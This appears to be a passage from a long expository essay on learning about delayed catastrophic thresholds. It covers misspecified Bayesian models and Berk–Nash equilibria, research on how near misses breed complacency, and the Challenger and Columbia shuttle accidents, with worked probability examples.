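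Forgetting the past leads to too much caution in one version and too little in the other, so the case for a cap depends on what the successors forget. The revised *Acting in the Darkness* has a single decision-maker and leaves out the precautionary principle. The argument for a cap also relies on successors being unable to cut back. Where cutting back would reduce the damage, as in Liski and Salanié's second theorem, successors who overestimated the legacy would tend to cut back too much and resume too late. A better remedy in either case is to keep a dated record of past levels so that successors can calculate the legacy.

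### How much depends on the assumptions

All these calculations assume that the planner knows the distribution of the delay. Liski and Salanié chose an exponential delay to keep the mathematics manageable, because the planner then needs only the current level, the highest level tried and the legacy to summarise the past. If harm always took exactly ten years to appear, the average delay in the example would be the same, but the legacy would stay at 40% for ten years and then drop to zero, so nine years without harm would give the planner no evidence of safety.

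Not knowing the average delay makes a quiet record much less reassuring. Suppose the actor that jumped to 40 thinks the average delay is equally likely to be 10 years or 100 years. After 20 quiet years the legacy is 24%, compared with 8% when the actor knows that the average is 10. After 50 quiet years it is still 17%, compared with less than 1%. Quiet years are stronger evidence against a catastrophe with a short average delay than against one with a long average delay, so by year 20 about 86% of the remaining legacy comes from the 100-year case. An actor that estimates the delay only from harms that have already appeared is likely to underestimate it, because the slowest harms have not appeared yet.

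The case for resuming also assumes that retreat has no effect on the delay. In many of the earlier hazard-rate models, lowering the level makes the catastrophe less likely to strike in any given year. This is another reason to cut back, but it makes the quiet years that follow less informative. If retreat lowered the rate from 0.1 to 0.02 a year, ten quiet years would reduce the legacy from 40% to 35%, rather than to 20%. An actor that treated those years as proof of safety would resume too early.

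The planner also receives no partial warnings, such as a near miss or a measurement that reveals the process under way. Suppose an inspection would detect a triggered catastrophe eight times in ten and never gave a false alarm. A clean result would have a likelihood ratio of 0.2 and would cut the probability that a catastrophe has already been triggered from 40% to about 12%, as much as 16 quiet years would. Guillouet and Martimort leave outside signals for later work, but conjecture that stronger evidence of having passed the tipping point would justify higher actions. That fits a model without retreat, but where retreat helps, the same evidence would be a reason to cut back.

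Most of these results concern a single planner. When several actors raise the same stock, they share one legacy, and each needs to know when the others raised it. Liski and Salanié mention a two-country example from an earlier version of their paper in which one country's commitment to stop emitting can lead the other to stop too. In the usual shared-resource problem, restraint by one user instead encourages the others to take more. *Racing with a rearview mirror* (Klein, Marlats and Ménager, 2026) examines rivals in a research race whose results arrive with a lag. The rivals alternate between investing and taking breaks, but the breaks disappear if the lag is short enough. Without a lag, they invest at a constant rate until they become too pessimistic about the innovation, and then stop for good. They are waiting for a discovery rather than a disaster, but their behaviour suggests that stopping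 and later resuming can also make sense for competing actors.

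## Priors and models that leave out the truth

The calculations so far assumed that the actor gives some probability to the truth. An actor whose prior leaves out the truth can apply Bayes' rule correctly forever and never reach it.

### A low probability and no probability

Take the incident rates used earlier, 2% a period below the threshold and 10% above it. Suppose the threshold is 45 and the actor runs at 50, but it thinks there is only a 1% chance that it is above the threshold. In 100 periods it can expect about ten incidents. Ten incidents and 90 quiet periods have a likelihood ratio of

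$$5^{10} \times \left(\frac{0.90}{0.98}\right)^{90} \approx 4{,}600$$

which raises the actor's estimate from 1% to about 98%. An actor that started at one in a million would still be below 1% after those 100 periods, but another 100 like them would bring it to about 95%. An actor that started at zero would stay there, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is zero.

A prior that is merely too optimistic delays learning, but enough data will correct it, provided that the data are more probable on one side of the threshold than on the other. If the prior gives the truth no probability, no amount of data will correct it. Economists call a set of hypotheses that excludes the truth a misspecified model. Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023) point out in *Which misspecifications persist?* that a pure Bayesian can never come to give positive probability to anything outside that set.

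People usually give a danger zero probability as a by-product of some simplification, rather than deliberately. Fudenberg and Lanzani mention omitted variables, equations of the wrong form, and biases such as overconfidence. Some of the models described earlier would also be misspecified in the wrong setting. For example, a planner that treats every level it has survived as safe gives zero probability to a catastrophe that is already on its way. If harm is delayed, years without harm cannot correct this planner, because it expects them.

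### Where beliefs settle when every hypothesis is wrong

To say where such an actor's beliefs end up, we need a measure of how far a hypothesis is from the truth. The usual one is relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the true probability of an outcome $y$ is $Q(y)$, and hypothesis $\theta$ gives it probability $Q_\theta(y)$, the relative entropy is

$$K(\theta)=\sum_y Q(y)\,\ln\frac{Q(y)}{Q_\theta(y)}$$

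For each outcome, the logarithm measures how much more probable the outcome is in reality than under the hypothesis. The sum averages these logarithms, weighting each by the outcome's true probability. It is zero if the hypothesis matches the truth exactly and positive otherwise.

Suppose the true incident rate is 10%, but the actor considers only 2%, 5% and 20%. Berk proved that beliefs concentrate on the hypotheses with the smallest relative entropy from the truth, even when all the hypotheses are wrong. Here the relative entropies are 0.084, 0.021 and 0.037, so the actor will become convinced that the rate is 5%.

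Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, give a short argument for why this happens. After $t$ periods, the odds of $\theta_1$ against $\theta_2$ are roughly

$$\text{prior odds}\times e^{\,t\,[K(\theta_2)-K(\theta_1)]}$$

because the average evidence per period approaches the difference between the two relative entropies. For 5% against 20%, that difference is 0.016. The likelihood ratio in favour of 5% is about 5 after 100 typical periods and about 3,000 after 500. The prior odds affect only how long this takes. Ghosh (2025), in *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning*, notes that the set on which beliefs gather does not depend on how the prior spreads its probability, although it does depend on which hypotheses the prior includes. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result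 to much more flexible models.

An actor can therefore be almost certain of a wrong answer, and more data makes it more certain. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) describes the ordinary posterior as bound to concentrate on a single "least bad" answer. The paper uses an alternative that stays spread out when the model is wrong, however much data comes in.

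If two hypotheses are equally close to the truth, beliefs may never settle. When the true rate is 10%, for example, rates of 5% and about 17% are equally close to it, as measured by relative entropy. An actor that considered only those two rates would keep switching between them forever, becoming nearly certain of 5% after a run of quiet periods and nearly certain of 17% after a run of incidents.

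### When the actor's choices produce the data

Berk's result is about an observer who has no influence on the data, but in a threshold problem, the level an actor chooses affects which incidents it sees. Esponda and Pouzo extended the result to this case with the Berk–Nash equilibrium. For a single decision-maker, the definition has five steps.

1. For each action $x$, let $Q(y\mid x)$ be the true probability of outcome $y$.
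2. List the hypotheses the actor considers possible. Each hypothesis $\theta$ gives a probability $Q_\theta(y\mid x)$ to every outcome of every action.
3. Let $\sigma(x)$ be the share of periods in which the actor takes action $x$. The distance of a hypothesis from the truth is its relative entropy for each action, weighted by these shares:

$$K(\sigma,\theta)=\sum_x \sigma(x)\sum_y Q(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{Q(y\mid x)}{Q_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

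4. The actor's belief gives probability only to the hypotheses with the smallest $K(\sigma,\theta)$.
5. Every action the actor takes is the best one available, given that belief.

A pattern of action is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if it and some belief together satisfy the last two conditions. The actor's belief determines what it does, its actions determine which data it gets, and those data support the belief. The belief only has to fit better than the alternatives the actor considers, whereas in an ordinary Nash equilibrium it would have to be correct. Esponda and Pouzo prove that such an equilibrium exists whenever the sets of actions and outcomes are finite, and that if behaviour settles down, it does so at one of these equilibria.

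An action the actor never takes has a share of zero, so its outcomes drop out of the sum. The actor can therefore believe almost anything about that action without meeting contrary evidence. If the belief also correctly predicts the results of the actions the actor does take, it is self-confirming. This can happen even when the actor's hypotheses include the truth. The aquifer manager in Tsur and Zemel's model, for example, may stop far too early and never find out.

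A misspecified model can also preserve an error about actions the actor takes all the time. In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, an instructor praises good performances and criticises bad ones, though neither has any effect on the student. Performances vary by chance, so an unusually bad one is likely to be followed by a better one. The instructor does not allow for this and concludes that criticism helps and praise does harm. If the instructor criticises every below-average performance, the criticised students improve by 0.8 standard deviations on average. In equilibrium, the instructor also criticises some above-average performances. Safety managers could make the same mistake, because a manager who tightens the rules after every unusually bad month will usually see fewer incidents the next month even if the rules do nothing.

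### An actor at 50 that has ruled out a threshold of 45

The actor in the earlier example operates at 50, and the threshold is 45. Suppose its engineers have ruled out any threshold below 60. Its equipment cannot run above 50, so it believes it can't reach the danger. Each unit of activity earns it 1 per period, and each incident costs it 100.

Suppose first that the actor doesn't know how often incidents happen below the threshold and estimates this background rate from its own record. It operates at 50, where the true rate is 10%, so it eventually concludes that the rate is 10% at every level up to 60. This belief has a relative entropy of zero because it matches the true incident rate at 50 exactly. The actor expects to earn 50 − 10 = 40 a period at 50 and 44 − 10 = 34 if it cut back to 44. But the true rate at 44 is 2%, so it would earn 44 − 2 = 42 there. The actor stays at 50 because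 it takes the excess incidents to be normal.

Both conditions for a Berk–Nash equilibrium hold, and the belief is self-confirming. The equilibrium is also stable, because running at 50 is strictly the best choice under every hypothesis that fits the data equally well, whether the threshold is 60 or 600. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, found that an action can be a long-run outcome only if it is optimal under all the best-fitting hypotheses. Vaughan's account of how NASA came to treat seal damage as routine partly resembles this case, because engineers came to expect the rate of anomalies they observed.

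Running at 44 for 100 periods could expose the error. The actor would expect about ten incidents and probably see about two. If the rate really were 10% everywhere, two or fewer would occur in only about one in 500 such trials. But the actor has to notice the mismatch and start to doubt its model. If it simply updates by Bayes' rule, it will combine its latest 100 periods at 50 with the 100 at 44, count 12 incidents in 200 periods, conclude that the rate is about 6% everywhere, and go back to 50. The combined record is about 22 times as probable under the true rates as under a uniform 6%, but the actor's hypotheses don't include the true rates. Esponda and Pouzo note that, in general, an actor with a misspecified model may go on holding wrong beliefs even if it never stops experimenting.

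Now suppose instead that the actor is certain that the background rate is 2%. In its model, every possible threshold lies above 50, so every hypothesis predicts two incidents in 100 periods. When ten occur, they are equally improbable under all of these hypotheses, and the posterior does not move at all. Yet the probability of ten or more incidents in 100 periods at a rate of 2% is

$$\sum_{k=10}^{100}\binom{100}{k}\,0.02^{k}\,0.98^{100-k}\approx 0.000034$$

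or about 1 in 29,000. At a rate of 10%, ten or more would occur more than half the time. Anyone who compared the count with the prediction would have good reason to discard the model.

The actor that is certain of the 2% rate can therefore discover its mistake more easily than the one that estimates the rate, even though its model is cruder and fits the data much worse. A model with an adjustable background rate can account for the extra incidents by raising that rate, which leaves no discrepancy to notice. This is a reason to fix the expected incident rate using data from lower levels before moving to a higher one, and to require an explanation if the observed rate then rises.

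### Learning that makes things worse or never settles

The actor at 50 learns nothing useful from its experience. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, show that experience can also lead an actor away from a belief that was correct at the start. In their model, a person overrates their own ability and never revises that opinion, but does learn about something else, such as their team's ability.

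Suppose a team leader overrates her own ability by one point. She delegates more work when she thinks her team is more able, and each point by which she misjudges the team's ability lowers output by half a point. At first she judges the team correctly and divides the work well, but output is still one point lower than she expects. Since she doesn't doubt herself, she concludes that the team is about two-thirds of a point weaker than she thought and that she has been delegating too much. She takes back some of the work, which lowers output further, and she concludes that the team is weaker still. If she learns the average result of each new arrangement before changing it again, her underestimate of the team grows from 0.7 to 1.1 to 1.4 points and approaches 2. At that point her predictions are correct on average, so she has no reason to revise her beliefs further.

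If each point of misjudgement reduces output by 0.9 points instead of 0.5, her underestimate approaches 10 points rather than 2. Heidhues and colleagues prove more generally that an overconfident person ends up further from the right action when wrong actions do more damage, because they need a gloomier view of the team to account for the losses they cause themselves.

Underconfidence is much less harmful. A leader who underrates herself by one point first sees better results than she expected and concludes that her team is stronger than it is. She then hands over too much work, and the resulting fall in output corrects part of her error about the team. If output falls by half a point for each point by which she overrates the team, she ends up overrating it by only two-thirds of a point.

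An operator that overrates its own safeguards could make the same mistake as the overconfident leader. If it has more incidents than it expected, it might blame careless customers and restrict them instead of improving the safeguards. In one exception to the theory, output depends only on the total ability of the leader and the team, so her two errors cancel out and she ends up acting correctly. *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* reports a laboratory test that supports the theory. Letting overconfident people experiment and gather new information did not help them, and in some cases it made their beliefs worse.

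In other cases the actor never settles on one action. Esponda and Pouzo give the example of a seller that can charge a price of 2 or 10. On average it sells 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one, but it considers only a limited range of straight-line demand curves, none of which passes through both points. If it always charges 2, the best-fitting curve implies that it would sell 10 units at a price of 10, for a revenue of 100 instead of 68, so it raises the price. If it always charges 10, the best-fitting curves imply a revenue of more than 50 at the low price, compared with 20 at the high one, so it lowers the price. In the only equilibrium, it charges 2 in 35 out of 36 periods and 10 in the other.

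Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, show that an actor's long-run beliefs depend on how often it has taken each action. In some examples the actor keeps switching actions but the share of time it spends on each one settles, while in others the shares keep changing too.

More patience does not necessarily help an actor whose model leaves out the truth. *Active learning with a misspecified prior* (Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack, 2017) studies an agent that gives zero probability to the truth, and fully describes its long-run behaviour when the agent considers only two hypotheses. It also gives an example with three actions in which beliefs converge if the agent cares only about the present but, according to *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026), may not converge if the agent is patient. A patient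 agent values information as well as immediate gains, so it may choose different actions and see different data. The 2026 paper also cites work by Lanzani (2025) in which even an agent that knows its model may be wrong can cycle. An actor that keeps tightening and relaxing its safeguards may therefore be using a model that can't explain what it sees, rather than responding well to noisy evidence as Tankov's society does.

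### When people give up a wrong model

Real people sometimes change their model, which pure Bayesian updating does not allow. *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors* (Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein, 2023) assumes that people drop a model once they notice data that are far more probable under a compelling alternative. For example, 1,000 heads in a row suggest a trick coin, while a typical mixed sequence of 1,000 tosses does not, even though a fair coin is equally unlikely to produce either exact sequence. By this standard, the actor that is certain of a 2% rate should give up its model, because its record of ten incidents is about 4,600 times as probable at a rate of 10%, and a threshold below 50 is an obvious explanation.

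But an operator may never add up its incidents. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues argue that people pay attention to data that are useful under their model, and often consider the data most likely to prove them wrong irrelevant. They describe a patient who is sure that she rarely recovers from a cold quickly without medicine. She therefore tracks how fast she recovers only when she takes it, and never learns that it does nothing, even though the information is available to her. An operator that is sure of its incident rate could likewise investigate and repair the cause of every incident without ever comparing the total with what it expected.

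Such people may still discover their error by accident, while tracking something they do care about. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues cite a bagel seller, studied by Steven Levitt, who charged the wrong price. A seller who misjudges demand at the current price will eventually notice from the profits, but may never notice a misjudgment about demand at other prices. In the threshold example, an operator that is certain of the 2% rate would budget 200 for incidents over 100 periods and spend about 1,000, so its accountants might find the error before its engineers did. The operator that estimates the rate would budget 1,000, and its spending would match.

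The theory also suggests that newcomers catch mistakes because they don't think they already know the answer, and so pay attention to data that others ignore. In the threshold example this would help only partly, because a newcomer who was unsure of the incident rate would count the incidents but might then accept a rate of 10% as normal.

Ba (2021), in *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts*, studies someone who keeps a model until the data are sufficiently more probable under a rival. She proves that a wrong model can survive against every possible rival, including the truth, if and only if it has a self-confirming equilibrium at which the person's behaviour has some chance of settling permanently. The belief that the rate is 10% everywhere meets this condition. At level 50, it gives every outcome the same probability as the truth does, so data from that level never favour the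 truth over it.

Whether a belief survives every rival also depends on how firmly the actor holds it at the start. Suppose the actor at 50 starts with equal probabilities for every whole-number rate from 1% to 99%, and will switch to a rival that makes the data 20 times as probable. A rival that predicted 10% from the start would eventually make the data about 99 times as probable, because the actor spread its early predictions over many wrong rates. If the actor had instead given 10% a prior probability of 0.9, the rival's advantage would never exceed 1/0.9, or about 1.1, and the actor would never switch. With equal priors the actor would switch, but not necessarily to the truth, because a rival that also assumes a rate of 10% everywhere would outperform its model by just as much as the truth would.

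Ba applies her results to investors. Extreme pessimists about the stock market stay out of it and never see evidence that they are wrong, while extreme optimists invest and gradually learn what the market is really like. In a threshold problem, an actor that places the threshold too low would also keep its activity low and remain mistaken. An optimistic actor is in a worse position than Ba's optimistic investors. It gets evidence from its higher level of activity, but it may misread that evidence, as the actor at 50 does, or the evidence may be a catastrophe.

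Competition between models does not reliably eliminate the wrong ones. In Fudenberg and Lanzani's model, each generation learns from the records of the one before, and models spread when they lead to better results. Occasionally a few people adopt a broader model. It can displace the old one if it leads its users to better actions, or if their actions produce new data that change the minds of people who still hold the old one. Neither happens when the old belief is self-confirming, because it already explains all the existing data and the broader model gives nobody a reason to act differently. Fudenberg and Lanzani also suggest that wrong beliefs are more likely to last in a closed group of people with the same preferences, because they all take similar actions and so produce similar data.

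A better-fitting model can lead to worse decisions if it is still wrong. Fudenberg and Lanzani mention an experiment by Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2022) in which people who saw evidence they couldn't explain made small adjustments to their model but did not usually arrive at the correct one. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) examines which wrong models survive when payoffs also depend on what other people do. Earlier work by He and Libgober, which Ba discusses, found that a wrong belief can be an advantage in such situations.

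### Checking the model, and what a check can miss

Updating within a model can't reveal that the whole model is wrong, so an actor needs a separate test. Model checking assesses how probable the observed data would be if the model were true. One method is to fit the model to the record, simulate thousands of records from the fitted model, and see whether the real one looks unusual among them.

For the actor that is certain of a 2% rate, only about one in 29,000 simulated records would contain ten or more incidents, so the model clearly fails. For the actor that estimates the rate at 10%, ten incidents in 100 periods is the expected number. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* reports the same difficulty with a statistical test, which detects a wrong model in simple cases but less easily when the model has many parameters to estimate.

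More of the same data does not solve this. Heidhues and colleagues prove that the overconfident person in their model passes such a test even with infinite data, because in the long run the person's false beliefs predict average output correctly and the remaining errors look like ordinary noise. The team leader in the example could check her forecasts against results for the rest of her career and find nothing wrong.

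A better check is to compare the true and false models on something they predict differently. If the actor at 50 spent time below 45 on its way up and kept dated records, it could compare the incident rates at the two levels without a new experiment. The records would show a jump from about 2% to about 10%. The actor might attribute the jump to better reporting by staff, which would add another adjustable parameter to its model. It could test that explanation by returning to 44 for a while with the same reporting rules. If better reporting were the cause, the rate would stay near 10%.

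Checking a model can also lead an actor to reject a correct one. An actor that runs 20 independent tests on a correct model, each with a 5% chance of rejecting it, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Ba finds a similar problem when people switch between models. If there is no limit on how many rival models a person considers at once, one of them may fit the noise so well that the person abandons even a true model. She proposes limiting the number of rivals and requiring stronger evidence when there are more of them.

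In some cases, checking the record cannot reveal that the model is wrong. Suppose the threshold is at 55 rather than 45, and the actor, operating at 50, has still ruled out every threshold below 60. Incidents occur in 2% of periods, just as it expects. Its record so far fits its model, and so would the results of a trial at a lower level. The actor can find its mistake in time only by re-examining why its engineers ruled out thresholds below 60, or by getting evidence from outside its own record. Otherwise, if it buys equipment that can run at 60, the first data to contradict its model will come from operating above the threshold.

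## Why near misses are often read as evidence of safety

An actor that has misjudged a danger sometimes gets a warning before a catastrophe. Suppose a lorry's brakes fail on a hill and the lorry stops in a hedge without anyone being hurt. The driver now knows that the brakes can fail, but if they remember mainly that nobody was hurt, they may drive again the next morning without having the brakes repaired.

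### What a near miss should do to the estimate

The likelihood ratio of a near miss is the product of two fractions:

$$\frac{P(\text{fault}\mid\text{above})}{P(\text{fault}\mid\text{below})}\times\frac{P(\text{no disaster}\mid\text{fault, above})}{P(\text{no disaster}\mid\text{fault, below})}$$

Here "above" and "below" refer to the danger threshold. The first fraction is usually greater than 1 because faults are more common above the threshold, and the second is usually less than 1 because those faults are harder to survive.

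In the earlier example, incidents occur in 2% of periods below the threshold and 10% above it, and the actor thinks there is a 20% chance that it is above. Suppose incidents below the threshold never end in disaster, while 30% of those above it do. An incident that ends well then has a likelihood ratio of 5 × 0.7, or 3.5, and raises the actor's estimate from 20% to about 47%.

If the actor hears about the incident before it knows the outcome, its estimate should first rise to 56% and then fall to 47% when it learns that the outcome was good. Some relief is therefore justified, but it is a mistake to lower the estimate below the initial 20%.

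Sometimes the estimate should fall. If nine in ten incidents above the threshold ended in disaster, the ratio would be 5 × 0.1, or 0.5, and surviving one would cut the estimate from 20% to 11%. The estimate should also fall when a safeguard works. Suppose a factory owner thinks there is a 20% chance that the sprinklers are faulty. Sound sprinklers put out 95% of small fires and faulty ones put out half. Small fires are equally common either way, so the likelihood ratio depends only on how the sprinklers perform. If they put out a fire, the ratio for a fault is 0.5/0.95, and the owner's estimate should fall to about 12%. If they fail and a passing worker smothers the fire with a coat, the ratio is 0.5/0.05, or 10, and the estimate should rise to about 71%. The factory's records might describe both events as a small fire with no damage.

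Definitions of a near miss often include both harm avoided by chance and harm avoided by safeguards. The National Academies' *Patient Safety* (2004) counts any act or omission that could have harmed a patient but did not, whether because of chance, prevention or mitigation. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, limit the term to good outcomes that depended on chance, and exclude those achieved by last-minute heroic efforts. Under the broader definition, a hospital could record more near misses because its checks had improved or because more patients were escaping harm only by chance, and it would have to read the individual reports to find out which.

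People who know different things about an activity can also interpret its near misses differently. ForConstructionPros' *Improve Jobsite Safety by Getting Workers to Report Near Misses* cites an analysis of 1.75 million incident reports from 297 organisations, which found 600 incidents without loss for every serious accident. A safety officer who trusts that ratio and counts 1,200 such incidents in a year will expect about two serious accidents. If none happens, the officer has little reason to relax, because there was about a 14% chance of that even if the ratio is right. A worker who doesn't know the ratio will estimate it from the same record, and 1,200 harmless incidents suggest that such incidents rarely hurt anyone. Both are reasoning sensibly, so to convince the worker, the officer has to show that the ratio holds for this workplace, and an average over 21 industries is weak evidence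 of that.

### Experiments on near misses

People also find near misses reassuring when the evidence doesn't justify it. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure, depending on the version they read. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and both ratings differed significantly from the rating after a failure. Only chance separated the near miss from the failure, so an organisation that judges its managers this way rewards luck. It also leaves both itself and the manager without much reason to look at what went wrong.

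A second set of experiments tested how people act after near misses. Participants planned a vehicle's daily operations in a computer simulation and could look up estimates of the damage to its wheels. In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same failure data, but only participants outside the comparison group got a final paragraph describing earlier near misses. Those who read that paragraph were more likely to choose the riskier option.

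This was not obviously a mistake. If the participants took the stated chance of failure as exact, they could learn nothing new about it from earlier escapes, but someone who distrusted the figure could. For example, a person who thought the chance of failure was equally likely to be 30% or 10% would start with an average of 20% and should lower it to about 16% after hearing of three escapes. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation and concluded that it did not account for the results. People with near-miss information felt that the situation was less risky, but they did not necessarily lower their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley suggest that the feeling comes from association and the estimate from following rules.

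A near miss may change what an actor does without changing its probability estimate. If so, a review that collects only managers' probability estimates would miss the effect, and giving managers better estimates might not remove it.

Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin argue in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (2011) that news of earlier near misses makes people underestimate a hazard. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011), participants who had experienced a near miss bought less insurance than those who had not, and some bought none. People who had escaped by chance were also less willing to evacuate before a hurricane. The effect appeared among experts in risk analysis and natural disasters as well as the public.

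In experiments published in 2012, Tinsley and colleagues found that a near miss can make people more or less cautious depending on how it is described. Participants who saw it as a disaster that did not occur underestimated later dangers and took fewer precautions, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more. The pattern held for decisions about household evacuation before a hurricane, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season, and deep-water oil drilling.

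Dillon-Merrill, in *How near misses influence disaster decision-making* (2020), calls the comforting reading a resilient near miss and the alarming one a vulnerable near miss. When a hurricane weakens just before reaching a city, residents may feel secure because the city was unharmed, or alarmed because it was spared only when the storm happened to weaken. Dillon-Merrill found that people who took the alarming view were more likely to protect themselves than people who took the comforting one. That comparison doesn't show whether the alarming view makes people more careful than they would have been without any near miss, or only keeps them from becoming less careful.

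Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, found that people who heard of a near miss with no bad consequences were less likely to protect themselves than people who heard of no near miss or of one with visible harm. The participants' general willingness to take risks was the same in every group, but their optimism differed and partly explained their choices.

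Behaviour outside the laboratory is less consistent. Dillon-Merrill describes a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of South Carolina residents who evacuated in 1996 before Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran threatened soon afterwards, the earlier evacuation played only a minor role in their decisions. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter*, a study of agricultural students in Ireland, cites some research in which farmers became more averse to risk after a near miss and other research in which they became more confident of their control. The experiments show that a near miss can make people less careful, but not how often this happens in ordinary life, where people can also talk to their neighbours, inspect the damage and watch the next forecast.

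### Challenger

NASA had far more information about its near misses than the participants in these experiments. On several shuttle flights before Challenger's last, hot gas had eroded the O-rings in the booster joints or blown past them. The physicist Richard Feynman writes in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report, that officials treated the success of those flights as evidence that it was safe to fly again. He compares this to playing Russian roulette and taking comfort from surviving the first shot.

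On an earlier shuttle flight, gas had eroded an O-ring to one-third of its radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius, so officials concluded that they had a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that a safety factor is meant to let a structure such as a bridge carry unexpected loads without damage. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing. The O-rings were not supposed to erode, so any erosion showed that the engineers did not understand the joint.

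NASA also had a formula, fitted to data on a similar material, that predicted how much rubber the gas would remove. Some of the data points were twice the predicted value. An error that large would by itself turn erosion of one-third of the radius into two-thirds. The strength of the gas jet added more uncertainty, because it depended on holes that formed unpredictably in the putty. In relying on the supposed safety factor, NASA assumed that the worst damage so far was close to the worst possible.

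In what Vaughan called the normalization of deviance, each anomaly that people accept becomes the standard for judging the next. The standard can loosen even if the equipment does not deteriorate. Suppose each flight damages a seal to a random depth, and managers accept any damage no deeper than the worst so far. When a flight exceeds that limit and lands safely, they raise the limit to the new depth. The second flight has a 1 in 2 chance of causing the deepest damage so far, the third a 1 in 3 chance, and so on. Over the nine flights after the first, if all land safely, managers will raise the limit about twice on average. Each increase looks small, and a safe landing seems to justify it.

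Feynman found that NASA had similarly relaxed its rules for the shuttle's main engines, which played no part in the accident. At first, NASA seems to have followed the aviation practice of testing two engines for twice the time it wanted to certify and counting a cracked turbine blade as a failure. When blades began to crack, NASA set a limit of 1,375 seconds at full power, the time at which inspectors had found the earliest cracks, and so gave up the twofold margin. Later tests found cracks after 1,150 seconds. NASA argued that only a broken blade was a failure and that inspectors could replace cracked blades between flights. By that definition, no engine had ever failed. Feynman allowed that this might be right, but it also meant that NASA treated cracked blades as maintenance work rather than as near misses.

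Estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Engineers also disagreed with each other about the main engines. Engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, put the chance of engine failure at 1 in 10,000, while NASA engineers at the Marshall centre put it at 1 in 300.

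The 24 safe shuttle flights before the Challenger accident could not have settled which estimate of the risk was right. That many safe flights have a probability of about 79% if the chance of loss is 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, and almost 100% if it is 1 in 100,000. Someone who began with even odds between the two figures should therefore still have given the engineers' figure a 44% chance after those flights. But a loss on any one flight is a thousand times as probable under the engineers' figure. Even someone who had given that figure only a 1% chance before the first flight should have raised it to about 89% after the accident.

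The damaged seals were better evidence of the risk than the landings, and they were available before the accident. Feynman argued that if failure were as rare as 1 in 100,000, NASA would have seen little but perfect flights, and that the troubles and near failures it did see were what a higher failure rate would produce. He also cited a safety officer's study of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, of which 121 had failed. Allowing for better designs and careful inspection, Feynman thought a failure rate a little below 1 in 100 was possible but 1 in 1,000 was probably unattainable. Officials had dismissed the comparison because the earlier rockets carried no crew.

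Vaughan regarded the managers' confidence as an honest mistake. Feynman also wrote that officials had fooled themselves, but he left open whether their figures were partly meant for outsiders.

### What recurred before Columbia

Seventeen years later, the foam that holed Columbia's wing had a similar history. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014), foam had struck the shuttle on at least seven earlier launches, and luck had prevented a disaster each time. In Vaughan's account, some foam struck on every mission. Seven safe landings would be weak evidence that the strikes were harmless, because even if one strike in ten were fatal, the chance of surviving seven would be 0.9 to the power of 7, or about 48%.

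NASA treated the damage as a maintenance problem, as it had the cracked turbine blades. The board that investigated the accident put much of the blame on NASA's safety climate, in which cost and schedule had taken priority over safety. If Vaughan's explanation of Challenger is right, this was to be expected, because redesigning a seal does not change how an organisation decides which anomalies are acceptable.

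### Whether the warnings were clear beforehand

One objection to stories like these is that people who know a disaster happened tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Investigators know which part failed, so they search its history for trouble and usually find some. Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen, quoted in Avoision's *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2019), report that several near misses came before every disaster and business crisis they studied. To know whether those near misses were useful warnings, we also need to know how many similar events were not followed by a disaster.

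Missions may have many anomalies and still end safely. McTigue, Parisi and colleagues count 362 anomalies on the 11 crewed Apollo missions, about 33 a mission, and every crew came home. If one of those crews had died, investigators would have had dozens of anomalies to choose from, and one of them would probably have looked like an obvious warning.

Aviation gives a rough idea of how weak such a warning can be. In a Newswise report on a study by Madsen and colleagues at Georgetown University, Madsen says that crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68% of commercial flights. Even if crews had made such an error before every accident, the likelihood ratio would be only 1/0.68, or about 1.5, because most safe flights have one too. An event that came before only half of all accidents but occurred on just 1% of safe flights would have a ratio of 50. Investigators who look only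 at accidents would rate crew error as the better warning, because it came before all of them.

Madsen concludes that airlines should learn more from seemingly harmless errors. His team examined the safety records of 64 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 to find which near misses the companies were overlooking. His conclusion can still hold despite the base rate, since an airline can learn from comparing routes or crews that have more errors than usual. But given the base rate, grounding an aircraft after each error would achieve very little.

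Engineers argued against launching Challenger in the cold before anyone knew the outcome, and others asked for pictures of Columbia's wing while the crew were still in orbit. Hindsight bias therefore cannot be the only reason the two shuttle accidents look foreseeable. To judge how good the engineers' warnings were, we would also need to know how often NASA's engineers had raised similar alarms before flights that went well.

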